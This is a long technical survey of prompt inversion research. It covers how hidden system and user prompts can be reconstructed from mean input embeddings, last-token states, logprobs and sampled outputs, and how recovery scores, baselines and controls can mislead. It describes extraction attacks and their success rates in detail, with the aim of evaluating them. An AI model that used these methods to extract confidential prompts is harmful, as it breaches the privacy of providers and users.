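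Other attacks did well on the last layer. The gradient search on GPT-2 Small reached 97.5% from last-layer states. SipIt's running time on the same model rose only slightly from the first layer to the last, for prompts of 20 to 200 tokens. Both attacks determine one token at a time, which keeps each search small. These results show that a last layer can retain enough information to recover the whole prompt, but they don't show how well either attack would do on Llama-2, which has far more layers than GPT-2 Small.

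How much of a prompt can be recovered from a single last-token state depends on the layer, and the effect of depth varies between models. Zhao and colleagues used Rep2Text to recover 16-token passages. With Llama-3.1-8B, the ROUGE-1 score was 0.48 at layers 10 and 15 and fell to 0.40 at layer 30. With Gemma-7B, it rose from 0.45 at layer 4 to 0.64 at layer 26 of 28. Exposing only Gemma's late layers would therefore be a poor way to hide the prompt, because this attack recovers the most from them.

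## What does a recovery score measure?

A recovery score measures how closely a reconstruction resembles the original prompt. Each score defines resemblance differently, but none distinguishes between what an attacker learned from the vector and what they could have guessed without it. For example, in a 2024 contest scored by cosine similarity, submitting the same sentence for every hidden prompt scored 0.63, while the best entry scored about 0.72.

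### One prompt, three reconstructions

Suppose a system prompt is "Offer a refund if the customer has a receipt." Three attacks return three different texts. If each word and the full stop count as one token, and capital letters don't matter, they score as follows:

| Reconstruction | Type | Exact match | Token F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a receipt if the customer has a refund. | Right tokens, wrong order | 0 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
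| Customers with receipts can have their money back. | Faithful paraphrase | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Offer a refund unless the customer has a receipt. | One condition reversed | 0 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Token F1 depends on the overlap, which is the number of tokens the two texts share. A token that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts once, as in the formula that Zhao and colleagues give for ROUGE-1. For texts of n and n′ tokens,

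F1 = 2 × overlap / (n + n′)

The paraphrase shares only the full stop with the original, so its F1 is 2 / (10 + 9), or 0.11. "Customers" and "receipts" don't count because the original has the singular forms.

BLEU is the geometric mean of the fractions of single tokens, pairs, triples and runs of four that match the original. When the condition is reversed, 9 of 10 tokens, 7 of 9 pairs, 5 of 8 triples and 3 of 7 runs of four match, which gives 0.66. Swapping "refund" and "receipt" keeps every token but breaks more of the long runs. The paraphrase has no pair in common with the original, so its BLEU score is zero.

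An attacker could learn the real refund rule only from the paraphrase, yet it has the lowest F1 and BLEU scores. That ranking makes sense if the attacker wants to copy a competitor's wording, but not if they want to know the policy. Exact match never rewards a reversed condition, but it scores all three texts zero.

Some studies also check whether each position holds the right token. In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (2025), the baseline model's reconstructions had a token F1 of 19.7% and a positional accuracy of 2.4%. Such a gap can come from a shift in position as well as from wrong order. If an attack returned the refund prompt perfectly but put "Please" in front, every later token would be shifted by one place, so positional accuracy would be zero even though token F1 would be 0.95.

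### What cosine similarity rewards

Cosine similarity would probably rank the paraphrase much higher, because text-embedding models learn to give similar vectors to texts with the same meaning. The other two reconstructions would probably score well too, since they share the original's subject and nearly all its words.

A vague guess can also score high. In *Adversarial inputs in embedding spaces*, Yüksel compared several guesses with the instruction "Convert this text into a sea shanty". "Transform this text into a sea shanty" scored 0.97, but "Make this text better" scored 0.62, slightly above the 0.61 for "Convert this text into song lyrics", even though a sea shanty is a song.

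*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tested seven ways to compare an instruction inferred from a model's answer with the real one. The harmonic mean of two word-overlap scores, BLEU and ROUGE-L, worked best, ahead of BERTScore and text-embedding similarity. The paper's explanation is that embedding-based scores can stay high when the wording differs in ways that matter. But its goal was to rate answers, so the result may not carry over to prompt inversion.

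The score also depends on which encoder computes the vectors. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), which attacks embeddings protected by noise, uses the encoder under attack, while Suhail and colleagues use separate pretrained encoders. A separate encoder is the stricter test for an attack like vec2text, because vec2text searches for text that scores high under the attacked encoder, and that text can still have the wrong details.

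Reconstructions can have high average similarity to the original texts even when almost none match exactly. In one set of results in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023), reconstructions from five encoders had average embedding similarities of 81% to 83%, but fewer than 1% matched the original exactly. Whether 81% is good depends on what a guess would have scored on the same texts.

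### One answer for every prompt

Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, ran the LLM Prompt Recovery contest in spring 2024. Google's Gemma model had rewritten about 1,300 texts according to hidden instructions, and competitors had to guess each instruction from the original and rewritten texts. They had no vector to invert, but the scoring raises the same problem as in inversion studies. The organizers scored each guess by embedding it and the true instruction with sentence-t5-base, a text-embedding model, and cubing the cosine similarity. According to *Business Understanding*, a page from one competitor's published notes, the cubing was meant to offset the overly high similarity scores that wrong answers get from embeddings.

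One competitor scored 0.60 by submitting "Improve the text to this." for every item, and 0.63 with another fixed sentence, which begins "Please improve this text using the writing style" and asks for the same meaning in a different tone. *Iteration 6. Few shot prompt engineering* (2024) reports scores from 0.51 to 0.62 when the same competitor gave a language model sample prompts and had it guess each instruction separately. *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* reports that its author's team finished the contest with 0.657, 0.059 behind the winner, which puts the best entry at about 0.72.

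Competitors called the fixed sentence a "mean prompt". The name is confusing because a mean prompt is a text whose vector lies near the centre of the vectors of many prompts, not an average of input embeddings. The use of mean pooling in sentence-t5-base to build its vectors adds to the confusion (payanotty, 2024, *LLM_Prompt_Recovery*).

Fixed texts scored even higher when they didn't have to make sense. One team used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly changes a text at random and keeps the best versions, to find a string close to as many likely prompts as possible. The team submitted the same string for every item and finished 13th of 2,175 teams, according to its own account in *Prompt Recovery Challenge*. Yüksel found that "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea" scored higher on average than any natural sentence. The winning team appended a nonsense string to real predictions, which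 payanotty says raised scores by up to 0.05. That could account for more than half of the winning team's lead over the mean prompt.

Adding a mean prompt also improved real predictions. The competitor whose notes describe the scoring joined the outputs of four fine-tuned models into one answer that scored 0.65 on the final leaderboard. Appending the mean prompt raised this to 0.67, according to *Solution Summary*. payanotty suggests that joining texts works roughly like averaging their vectors, so appending the mean prompt would pull the answer's vector towards the centre.

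### Why a central text scores well

Let u₁ to u_N be the vectors of the hidden prompts, each rescaled to length 1, and let m be their average. A fixed guess whose vector a also has length 1 gets a mean cosine similarity of

(a · u₁ + a · u₂ + … + a · u_N) / N = a · m

This is largest when a points in the same direction as m, and it then equals ‖m‖, the length of m. The contest's prompts were all instructions to rewrite a text, so their vectors pointed in similar directions and m was long. If the vectors had pointed in all directions equally, m would have been close to zero and no fixed guess would have scored well.

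The length of m also depends on how similar the prompts are to one another. Its square is the average cosine over all pairs of prompts, counting each prompt paired with itself. With 1,300 prompts, the self-pairs hardly matter, so if two different prompts have an average cosine of ρ,

‖m‖ ≈ √ρ

Because √ρ is larger than ρ for any ρ between 0 and 1, guessing the centre of a collection scores better on average than guessing a real prompt picked at random from it.

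If the mean prompt was equally similar to every hidden prompt in the contest, a cubed score of 0.63 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.86. In that case, pairs of hidden prompts had an average cosine of at least 0.73. If the similarities varied, the mean cosine was below 0.86, because varied cosines have a higher average cube than equal cosines with the same mean. *Iteration 6. Few shot prompt engineering* gives an extreme example in which two cosines of 0.5 have an average cube of 0.125, while cosines of 1 and 0 have the same mean but an average cube of 0.5. The best direction for the cubed score can also differ somewhat from m.

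Even a text that wasn't an instruction scored well above zero. According to *Business Understanding*, submitting the original passage as the guess scored 0.38, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.72. The winner's score corresponds to a cosine of about 0.89, only 0.17 higher.

One way to make such scores easier to read is to measure how much of the distance from the fixed guess to a perfect score an attack covers:

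(score − fixed-guess score) / (1 − fixed-guess score)

The winning entry's score of 0.716 closes about 23% of the gap between guessing (0.63) and a perfect score (1), since (0.716 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 0.23. This percentage gives a better sense of the improvement over guessing than the raw score does, but it isn't the share of prompts that the winner recovered.

The fixed-guess score depends on how similar the test prompts are, so it has to come from the same test set. According to the notes, "Improve the text to this." scored 0.60 in the contest but as low as 0.38 on the competitor's own examples. Alhalawani and colleagues used prompts that were very similar to one another, so a fixed sentence asking for "hello" and some arbitrary word might have come close to their attack's average cosine of 0.82.

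### Testing a decoder without the right vector

Researchers can measure how much a decoder can guess by training it on the usual texts with every vector replaced by the same constant. The decoder then learns what such prompts have in common and nothing about any individual prompt. If it scores as well as the real attack, the attack's score is no evidence that the vectors reveal anything. Removing the vectors only after training is a weaker test, because a decoder trained with real vectors may write nonsense without them, and the test would then underestimate how much a decoder can guess.

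Research on reading text from brain activity shows why this control matters. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) retested models that turn EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, into the sentence a person is reading. They trained models on either recordings or random noise, then tested each on both. A model built on the language model BART and trained on real recordings had a single-word BLEU score of 13.69 on real recordings and 13.87 on noise. Training on noise instead also made little difference to the scores. The models often began their output with "He was…", whatever the person had read.

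The same study also found that earlier work had used teacher forcing during testing, which means giving the decoder the correct previous word before it predicts the next one. Teacher forcing raised BART's score to 39.31 on real recordings and 39.34 on noise. An attacker doesn't have the correct previous words, so token accuracy measured this way would be a poor measure of prompt inversion. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) notes that the practice has persisted in brain decoding.

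A different control gives a normally trained decoder the vector of another prompt. If the score stays the same, the decoder isn't using the vector. If the score falls, the decoder is using it, but the size of the fall overstates how much the vector helps, because the wrong vector steers the decoder toward the other prompt, which is usually a worse guess than a central one. With the contest's numbers, a perfect reconstruction of a random other prompt would score about 0.40 (a cosine of about 0.73, cubed), while the mean prompt scored 0.63. An attack that scored 0.63 would therefore look much better than chance under this control, even though it did no better than a fixed sentence.

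The other prompt should also be the same length as the target, because length alone can raise the score. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, replaced magnetic recordings of brain activity with noise of the same duration and still got 66.3% accuracy, because the model could infer enough from each recording's length. Accuracy fell to near chance once every recording had the same length and no stimulus appeared in both training and testing. Prompt inversion has a similar risk when the decoder is given the number of tokens to write, as in Rep2Text.

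### Recognizing a prompt and guessing its order

A decoder may output text from its training data instead of reconstructing a new prompt. To test this, researchers can look up the training text whose vector is closest to the target and score it as the reconstruction. If this lookup scores as well as the decoder, the attack may fail on prompts unlike any in its training data. *LLM Prompt Recovery 银牌方案总结* (Roschild.Rui, 2024) describes a Kaggle team's entry that included such a lookup. A network predicted a prompt's vector and returned the closest of about 1.4 million collected prompts. The lookup raised the team's score noticeably, but only when the collection was good enough.

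A bag-of-tokens baseline tests whether a vector's information about word order contributed to the result. Researchers give a language model the prompt's true tokens in random order and ask it to reconstruct the original prompt. The ten tokens of the refund example have about 1.8 million distinct orders, but most language models would probably choose the right order because offering refunds for receipts is far more common than the reverse. An exact match on this prompt would be weak evidence that the vector encodes order. Prompts whose tokens allow two equally plausible instructions, such as "Reveal the code, never the key", would make a better test.

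This baseline starts from a perfect bag of tokens, which a real attacker may not have. An attack can therefore score lower than the baseline and still get some order information from the vector. A fairer version gives a language model only the tokens the attack recovered, shuffled, and tests whether it can order them as well as the attack did. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that their study lacks a bag-of-words baseline and the wrong-vector and retrieval controls.

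### Shared templates

Randomly splitting prompts into training and test sets can put near-copies of the training prompts in the test set. If a thousand prompts differ only in a company's name, the decoder can learn their shared template during training and use the vector only to fill in the name. Researchers can prevent this by putting all prompts that share a template in the same set, much as Zhang and colleagues did with repeated stimuli.

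The Kaggle competitor scored 0.81 when training and testing on prompts that GPT-4 had reconstructed, but about 0.6 on the contest's hidden prompts, according to *Iteration 7. Pause and analysis* (2024). The shared source of the training and test prompts might explain some or all of this difference, but the hidden prompts may also have been harder.

Prompts can resemble each other even without an obvious template. *Prompt Recovery Challenge* avoided training sets written entirely by a language model because it found their vocabulary and range of topics too narrow. A test set generated by one model could have the same problem and make a fixed guess score higher than it would on prompts written by many developers.

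Templates also inflate scores within a single prompt. Suppose a 20-token prompt consists of 17 tokens from a public template and a three-token discount code. An attacker who copies the template and guesses all three code tokens wrong gets a token F1 of 0.85 without learning anything secret. Scoring only the three tokens that vary would reduce the F1 to zero.

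## How do averages and prompt-level representations compare?

On current evidence, an attacker can recover a prompt's words more directly from the mean input embedding, while a prompt-level representation can also reveal their order. It's less clear which reveals more overall, because nobody appears to have inverted both from the same current language model. The closest experiments date from 2016 to 2020 and used older sentence vectors.

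In the table below, "proved" entries follow from mathematics, sometimes under conditions described in earlier sections. "Measured" entries have been tested, and "inferred" entries are reasonable guesses from other evidence. "Distinguishable" means that, by the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, two prompts that differ in the given respect almost never share a last-token state, though an attacker may have no practical way to tell which prompt produced a given state.

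| | Mean input embedding | Text-embedding vector | Last-token state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Complete for 99.8% of sentences of up to 25 words, with older word vectors (measured) | Token F1 of 98.6 at 16 tokens and about 58 at 125, according to Morris and colleagues (measured) | About half of 16 tokens, according to Zhao and colleagues (measured) |
| Counts | Proportions at best; exact counts if some token occurs once (proved) | Repeats probably leave some trace (inferred) | Distinguishable (proved) |
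| Order | None (proved) | Up to 92% of 32-token passages exactly right (measured) | Distinguishable (proved); partly recovered (measured) |
| Negation | Can include "not", but not what it applies to (proved) | Older encoders kept it in one published example (measured) | Distinguishable (proved) |
| Length | Same for a prompt and two copies of it (proved); norm gives a clue (measured) | 82–87% accuracy over eight length ranges, with an older encoder (measured) | Distinguishable (proved) |
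| Decoder training | Unnecessary (measured) | Usual, but some attacks avoid it (measured) | Usual (measured) |
| Access needed | Embedding matrix, or one query per token (proved) | Queries or leaked pairs (measured) | Model weights, or states for the attacker's own texts (inferred) |
| Noise | One token's effect shrinks as 1/n (proved) | Depends on how close the vectors of similar texts are (inferred) | No guaranteed gap between states, so small errors may matter (inferred) |
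| Largest input tested | Film reviews, with older word vectors (measured) | Summaries averaging 304 tokens, scored only by similarity (measured) | 256 tokens (measured) |

The last column covers a single hidden state, whereas attacks like the one in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* use the states at every position and so have far more information about the prompt.

An attacker who has the embedding matrix can run basis pursuit on an average without training a model. Elaasar and Lopes, by contrast, needed about 61 hours on five graphics processors to train their attack on text-embedding-3-small, and 32 hours for GTR-base. But a decoder needs training only once per encoder, and it then works on every vector that the encoder produces.

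The evidence on noise is the most limited. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Large Language Model* (2026) pooled vectors over blocks of four tokens and added noise, and inversion attacks then recovered no meaningful wording. Because the experiment combined the two, it can't show which one stopped the attacks. Pooling four tokens at a time is also very different from averaging a whole prompt.

### Testing one property at a time

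A probing experiment trains a small classifier to predict one property of a text from its vector. *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (Adi, Kermany and colleagues, 2016) used probing to compare averages of word2vec word vectors with learned sentence vectors. The learned vectors were the final states of an LSTM trained to compress a sentence and reproduce it. The word2vec vectors and the LSTM were trained on the same million Wikipedia sentences, and the comparisons used vectors of equal size, from 100 to 1,000 coordinates.

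In the length test, the classifier sorted sentences into eight length ranges. Always choosing the most common range would have been right 20.1% of the time. The classifier was right 45% to 65% of the time using the averages, and 82% to 87% of the time using LSTM vectors with enough coordinates.

To test word content, the classifier received a sentence vector and a word vector and decided whether the word occurred in the sentence. With 100 or 300 coordinates, the averages beat the LSTM by a wide margin, though they did worse at larger sizes. For both kinds of vector, accuracy fell roughly linearly as sentences got longer.

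In the word-order test, the classifier received a sentence vector and two words from the sentence, and predicted which word came first. It reached 91% accuracy with 1,000-coordinate LSTM vectors and 70% with the averages. When Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector, accuracy dropped by only about three percentage points, which confirms that most of the 70% came from general patterns in English word order. When they shuffled the sentences, accuracy with the averages fell to chance, while the LSTM did almost as well as before.

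The averages contain information about length because of their norm. If each token vector is a shared part c plus an independent random part with an average squared norm of σ², the expected squared norm of an n-token average is

‖c‖² + σ²/n

This shrinks as n grows, but the shared part, c, can hide the change. With the norms Hadfield reports for BERT's table, the average of ten random tokens would have a norm of about 0.99, compared with 0.94 for both 100 and 500 tokens. An attacker who subtracts c first would see a much clearer drop, from about 0.33 for ten tokens to 0.11 for 100 and 0.05 for 500. Real prompts don't consist of random tokens, so their norms would follow this pattern less closely. Rescaling the average to norm 1 would remove this clue.

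Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, ran ten probing tests on sentences of 5 to 28 words from books. In the four tests relevant here, a classifier had to predict a sentence's length in six ranges, which one of 1,000 words it contained, whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and whether its two clauses had been swapped. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. All the LSTMs were bidirectional and started from the same fastText word vectors as the average.

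| Sentence vector | Length | Word content | Swapped words | Swapped clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 20.0 | 0.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Average of word vectors | 66.6 | 91.6 | 50.8 | 54.8 |
| LSTM with random weights | 73.3 | 88.8 | 70.6 | 68.3 |
| LSTM trained to translate into French | 80.1 | 58.3 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| LSTM trained to reproduce its input | 99.1 | 17.5 | 71.9 | 71.7 |

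The LSTM with random weights revealed words almost as well as the average did, and it also revealed their order, so reading a text in order doesn't by itself make the words hard to recover. Training the LSTM to translate improved the order scores a little but cut the word score by about 30 points. Training a language model to predict the next token might have the same effect, but these results can't show that it does.

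*Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) applied tests from this set to the last-token states of language models. It sorted lengths into three ranges instead of six, so its length scores aren't comparable with those in the table.

### Why a probe is not a reconstruction

A probe has a much easier task than an inversion attack because it chooses from a predefined, smaller set of answers. The 91.6% accuracy for averages measures how often a probe identifies which of 1,000 listed words appears in a sentence, when exactly one does. An attacker has to choose every token from the whole vocabulary. Even if an attacker got each of 20 tokens right 91.6% of the time, independently, they would get all 20 right for only 17% of texts. Recovering word order is just as hard. Twenty words form 190 pairs, so a method that orders 91% of pairs correctly still gets about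 17 wrong.

A probe can also fail to recover information that a representation contains. The LSTM trained to reproduce its input had the lowest word score in the table, 17.5%, even though it had to pass the words to its decoder to do that task well. Conneau and colleagues suggest that it stored the words in a complex form that their classifier couldn't read.

Adi and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. On shuffled sentences, their classifiers could still predict sentence length, word content and word order from the LSTM's vectors about as well as before. But the LSTM's own decoder reproduced the text much less accurately, and its BLEU score fell from 32.5 to 8.2 out of 100. The decoder had learned to generate normal English, so it reconstructed shuffled sentences badly even though the vectors still encoded their words and order. A low reconstruction score on an unusual prompt may have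 the same cause.

### The closest matched reconstruction

In *Vec2Sent*, Kerscher and Eger (2020) reconstructed whole sentences from both averages and learned vectors. This is closer to a matched inversion test than Song and Raghunathan's experiment, which scored only unordered words. For each kind of vector, Kerscher and Eger trained the same type of recurrent decoder on 1.4 million news sentences, then tested it on 10,000 sentences from the following year. No sentence had more than 15 tokens.

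The averages came from vectors for words and parts of words. InferSent learned from pairs of sentences in which one may imply the other, QuickThought from neighbouring sentences, and LASER from translation. SBERT is a version of BERT fine-tuned to compare sentences, and it uses mean pooling. The two middle columns show percentages of sentences:

| Vector | Coordinates | All words right, in any order | Exact match | BLEU |
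|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 300 | 43.2 | 15.2 | 33.5 |
| InferSent | 4,096 | 23.2 | 21.2 | 53.5 |
| QuickThought | 4,800 | 22.3 | 20.0 | 48.1 |
| LASER | 1,024 | 33.6 | 18.5 | 52.9 |
| SBERT | 1,024 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 21.5 |

The average was best for recovering the words, even though it had the fewest coordinates. But when the decoder had all the right words, it ordered them correctly only 35% of the time with the average, compared with 91% with InferSent. The average contains no information about order, so the decoder must have got those 35% right from its knowledge of English. A current language model would probably order the words better.

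Kerscher and Eger report that 96.5% of LASER's sentences with the right words also had them in the right order, but the exact-match and any-order columns imply 55%, so one of LASER's figures must be wrong. The any-order figure is more doubtful, because the exact-match figure agrees with their ranking of the encoders.

In one example, a man named Stoller says that he is "not sure". The text decoded from the average kept his name but dropped the "not", which reversed his meaning. The texts decoded from InferSent, QuickThought and LASER vectors all kept the "not" but got his name wrong. If the same thing happened with a system prompt, someone could recover whom a rule is about from the average and what the rule says from the learned vector. One example is weak evidence, though Kerscher and Eger call their examples representative to some degree.

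The comparison was also unfair to the average in two ways. InferSent's vectors had almost 14 times as many coordinates, and the recurrent decoder is poorly suited to inverting an average. Lee and colleagues used basis pursuit, also with 300 coordinates, to recover complete bags of words for 99.8% of somewhat longer sentences. If an attacker could do as well here and then order the words correctly 35% of the time, the exact-match rate would be about 35%, compared with InferSent's 21%. This estimate is rough because the 35% comes from sentences whose words the decoder had already recovered, and those were probably easier.

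### Good for meaning, bad for wording

SBERT had the lowest BLEU score of the nine encoders that Kerscher and Eger tested, but it did best on tasks such as classifying reviews by sentiment. A vector can therefore represent meaning well and still be hard to turn back into the original text.

This matters for a 2026 result that might seem to answer the question of this section. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* gave a language model, Qwen3-14B, 1,024 image captions and asked it to imagine each scene. It then compared averages of the model's last-layer hidden states with vectors that a separate vision model had computed from the images. If uᵢ is the language model's vector for caption i and vᵢ is the vector of the matching image, the method builds two tables of similarities:

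Kᵢⱼ = uᵢ · uⱼ and Lᵢⱼ = vᵢ · vⱼ

The alignment score measures how well the two tables agree after centring. It is high if captions have similar vectors whenever their images look alike. Averaging over the generated tokens scored 0.410. Averaging over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184, about the same as the best single positions near the end of the prompt.

These are hidden states from the last layer, not input embeddings, so the result doesn't show that an averaged prompt reveals little. The alignment score can also rise when the vectors leave out differences in wording. If "a disused power plant" and "a closed power station" had the same vector, alignment could go up because the images look alike, but an attacker could no longer tell which caption had produced it.

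Whether the prompt average or the last prompt token captures meaning better depends on the measure. In a test of whether captions had the same nearest neighbour as their images, the average did slightly better, at 2.7% against 2.2%. In a clustering test, it did slightly worse.

### When each vector would reveal more

The main argument for the average is that it's linear. A token contributes the same vector wherever it occurs, so an attacker can write down the equations and estimate when they will stop working. Luan, Eisenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse, Dense, and Attentional Representations for Text Retrieval*, give one such estimate for bags of words compressed with a random matrix, which is what averaging random token vectors does, apart from the division by n. Suppose a search scores each document by how many of the query's words it contains. If the query has at most q distinct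 words and each document at most D, the compressed vectors rank any two documents wrongly with probability at most β as long as the number of coordinates is at least

24 × q × D × ln(4/β)

For a one-word query and a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 1,050 coordinates for 10-word documents and 52,600 for 500-word documents. This is a cautious guarantee, and sparse recovery can succeed with far fewer coordinates. But the formula shows that the number of coordinates needed grows in proportion to the number of distinct words. Nobody has a comparable formula for a trained network.

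*Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) points out that pooling merges two texts when their token vectors have similar means, even if the vectors are spread differently around those means. This happened with the two colliding bags in the three-coordinate example.

Learned vectors can lose exact words for less predictable reasons. Luan and colleagues tested how well search methods could find the passage containing a query among three million candidates. A search vector based on BERT did worse than BM25, a standard formula based on word counts, especially for long passages. But BM25 uses uncompressed word counts, so the test doesn't show that an average would have done better than the BERT vector with the same number of coordinates.

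Unlike an average, a contextual vector can include token order and make better use of limited space. An average treats a predictable "the" like any other token, whereas a network could in principle leave out what a decoder can guess and use the space for the rest. That would make ordinary prompts easier to recover and could make unusual ones harder. But Luan and colleagues cite a proof that to preserve the similarities within every possible set of texts to within an error ε, an encoder needs a number of coordinates that grows in proportion to 1/ε². Real prompts may be easier than this worst case.

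If the attacker has the embedding matrix, the average would probably reveal more when the secret is a distinctive word, such as a name or product. The contextual vector would probably reveal more about a rule that depends on word order, like "Reveal the code, never the key". For a short, conventional instruction, the average might be enough to recover the exact wording, because a language model can usually predict the word order.

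### A fair experiment

One experiment could test most of these predictions. It would use a decoder-only model whose input embeddings and hidden states have the same number of coordinates, say 4,096. The researcher would run a set of prompts through the model and save each prompt's mean input embedding and last-token state as 16-bit numbers. To include a text-embedding vector, they could fine-tune a copy of the model for text search and save its final state for the same prompts.

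The prompts should come in fixed lengths, such as 10, 25, 50, 100, 250 and 500 tokens. Some should be ordinary system prompts, some should contain random codes, and some should come in pairs with the same tokens but opposite meanings. Prompts that share a template should all go in the same set, either training or test.

The researcher then trains a separate decoder for each kind of vector, using the same starting model, training prompts and computing budget. Before training, they should subtract each kind's mean vector and rescale the coordinates, so that a large component shared by all its vectors doesn't put one decoder at a disadvantage. They should report basis pursuit separately. The trained decoders show which kind of vector is easier to decode with equal training resources, while the best attack on each kind better indicates the risk.

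Token recovery and order recovery need separate scores. For tokens, researchers can report token F1 and the share of prompts with every token and its count correct. For order, they can give a decoder the true tokens in random order, with and without the vector being tested, and compare how often it restores the prompt. The average input embedding can't help the decoder because it can be computed from the tokens alone, so if it seems to help, the experiment has a flaw. Any improvement from the last-token state measures how much information about order the decoder can extract from it.

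The average input embedding would be the greater risk if it recovered tokens clearly better and the last-token state added little information about their order. If the last-token state recovered tokens nearly as well and also correctly ordered prompts that a language model alone orders wrongly, it would be the greater risk. The results could also be split, with the average doing better on long prompts and random codes and the last-token state doing better on short rules.

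Published results suggest that the average should allow more tokens to be recovered than the last-token state at every prompt length. Rep2Text recovers only about half of a 16-token passage from a last-token state, while the estimate for random vectors suggests that basis pursuit could recover about 300 distinct tokens from an average with 4,096 coordinates. A narrow gap would therefore be surprising, and it would suggest that Rep2Text's low scores are due to a weak decoder. The researcher should also repeat the test with twice as much training data. If the last-token scores are still rising, the experiment has not yet found how much of the prompt can be recovered from that state.

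## How much of a system prompt do a model's outputs reveal?

A model's answers usually reveal what its system prompt is for, but rarely its exact wording. An attack exactly recovered 60% of a set of short user prompts from one model's outputs, but the best result on system prompts is 2 exact matches out of 500.

Most outsiders see only a model's answers and sometimes its logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. The prompt's input embeddings and hidden states normally stay on the provider's servers, so most measurements on system prompts come from outputs. Suhail and colleagues note that some deployed models have disclosed their system prompts when asked directly.

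### From logprobs to a hidden state

Logprobs contain traces of the prompt that don't affect the next word. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and colleagues replaced one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without the change. Far from the changed word, the probabilities of likely tokens had almost returned to their original values, but many of the bits that store the full list of probabilities still differed. Most of the difference was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which a reader of the answer never sees.

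The attack uses the full list of logprobs for a single position, which has 32,000 numbers for Llama 2. It splits the list into 42 pieces and feeds them to a T5-base model trained on 2.33 million instructions to write out the prompt. The attack exactly recovered 27% of held-out prompts from Llama 2 7B and 23% from its chat version. The decoder handled at most 64 tokens.

Most of the 32,000 numbers are redundant, as Nazir and colleagues later proved. In the formula p = softmax(Wh), let wᵢ be the row of W for token i. Then

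log pᵢ = wᵢ · h − log Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for every token, so subtracting the logprob of a reference token r removes it:

log pᵢ − log pᵣ = (wᵢ − wᵣ) · h

Each difference is one linear equation for the hidden state h. If h has D coordinates, D independent equations determine it, and all the other logprobs follow from h and W. An attacker who doesn't know W gets Ah instead, where A is an unknown D × D matrix. Ah is enough for an attack with a trained decoder, because A is the same for every prompt and the decoder can learn to work with it. Nazir and colleagues used D + 100 randomly chosen tokens, since some rows of W are nearly dependent.

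Someone with enough logprobs therefore has the equivalent of a last-token state, but not the mean input embedding.

The logprob attacks also suggest that last-token states contain more information than Rep2Text could extract. Nazir and colleagues' decoder reached a token F1 of 77 using logprobs from one position of Llama 2. The comparison is rough, because their decoder was trained on over three times as many examples as Rep2Text, and instructions are probably easier to guess than Rep2Text's Wikipedia passages.

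### Why several steps help

Services rarely return a full list of logprobs, but some let users raise the score of a chosen token. The smallest increase that makes that token the most likely one reveals its logprob. This takes several queries per token, so the number of queries an attack makes depends largely on how many logprobs it needs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that their method, PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), could use 21 steps of an answer and still need fewer logprobs than the older attack needs for one step.

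Each step of the answer produces a new hidden state, which depends on the prompt and on the answer so far. A prompt detail that doesn't affect the first word may matter later, when the model is about to use it. In one example, the decoder identified the prompt word "afraid" only when the model wrote "fear", and "felt" only when the model wrote "have".

The table shows the percentage of prompts that the logprob attacks recovered exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat. None of the tests measured recovery of system prompts. The general instructions come from the same collection as the decoder's training prompts, but the decoder was not trained on the other two sets.

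| Attack | Steps in training | Steps in test | General instructions | Code requests | Conversation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| PILS | 1 | 1 | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| PILS | 16 | 16 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| PILS | 16 | 32 | 45.4 | 56.7 | 9.9 |
| PILS | 32 | 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

Nazir and colleagues highlight the code requests, where exact recovery rose to 60%, from 17% with the best earlier attack, output2prompt. That text-only attack, from *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024), relied on different evidence, since it used 64 answers but no logprobs.

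Much of the gain came from the extra steps. The decoder trained on 16 steps recovered 23.4% of the code requests with 16 steps and 56.7% with 32, without retraining. Nazir and colleagues think this is because chat models tend to paraphrase the request as they answer, so a longer answer covers more of it. The gain was much smaller for conversation requests.

Results also depend on the target model. With 32 steps, PILS recovered only 21.6% of the code requests from the newer Llama 3 Instruct. A decoder trained on Llama 2 7B Chat did poorly on Mistral 7B Instruct, with a token F1 of 37.7 for general instructions, compared with 61.0 for output2prompt. An attacker would therefore probably need to train on logprobs from the target itself.

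### Working from answers alone

Without logprobs, an attacker sees only the tokens the model chose. Researchers have tried to make up for the missing information by collecting more answers, using the model's weights, guessing repeatedly, or using a model that writes backwards. All the results in this part are for user prompts.

Zhang and colleagues' output2prompt reconstructs each hidden prompt from 64 answers, sampled from Llama 2 7B Chat with enough randomness to make them differ. A T5-base encoder processes each answer separately, and the decoder then writes one prompt from all the results. They trained output2prompt on 30,000 prompts, about 1% as many as the logprob attacks used. It exactly recovered 21.1% of the test prompts, nearly as many as Morris and colleagues' attack, and its token F1 was 79.5. Using 256 answers instead of 64 raised BLEU by less than one point. On prompts that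 real users had shared from ChatGPT, exact match was close to zero and token F1 fell to 29.5.

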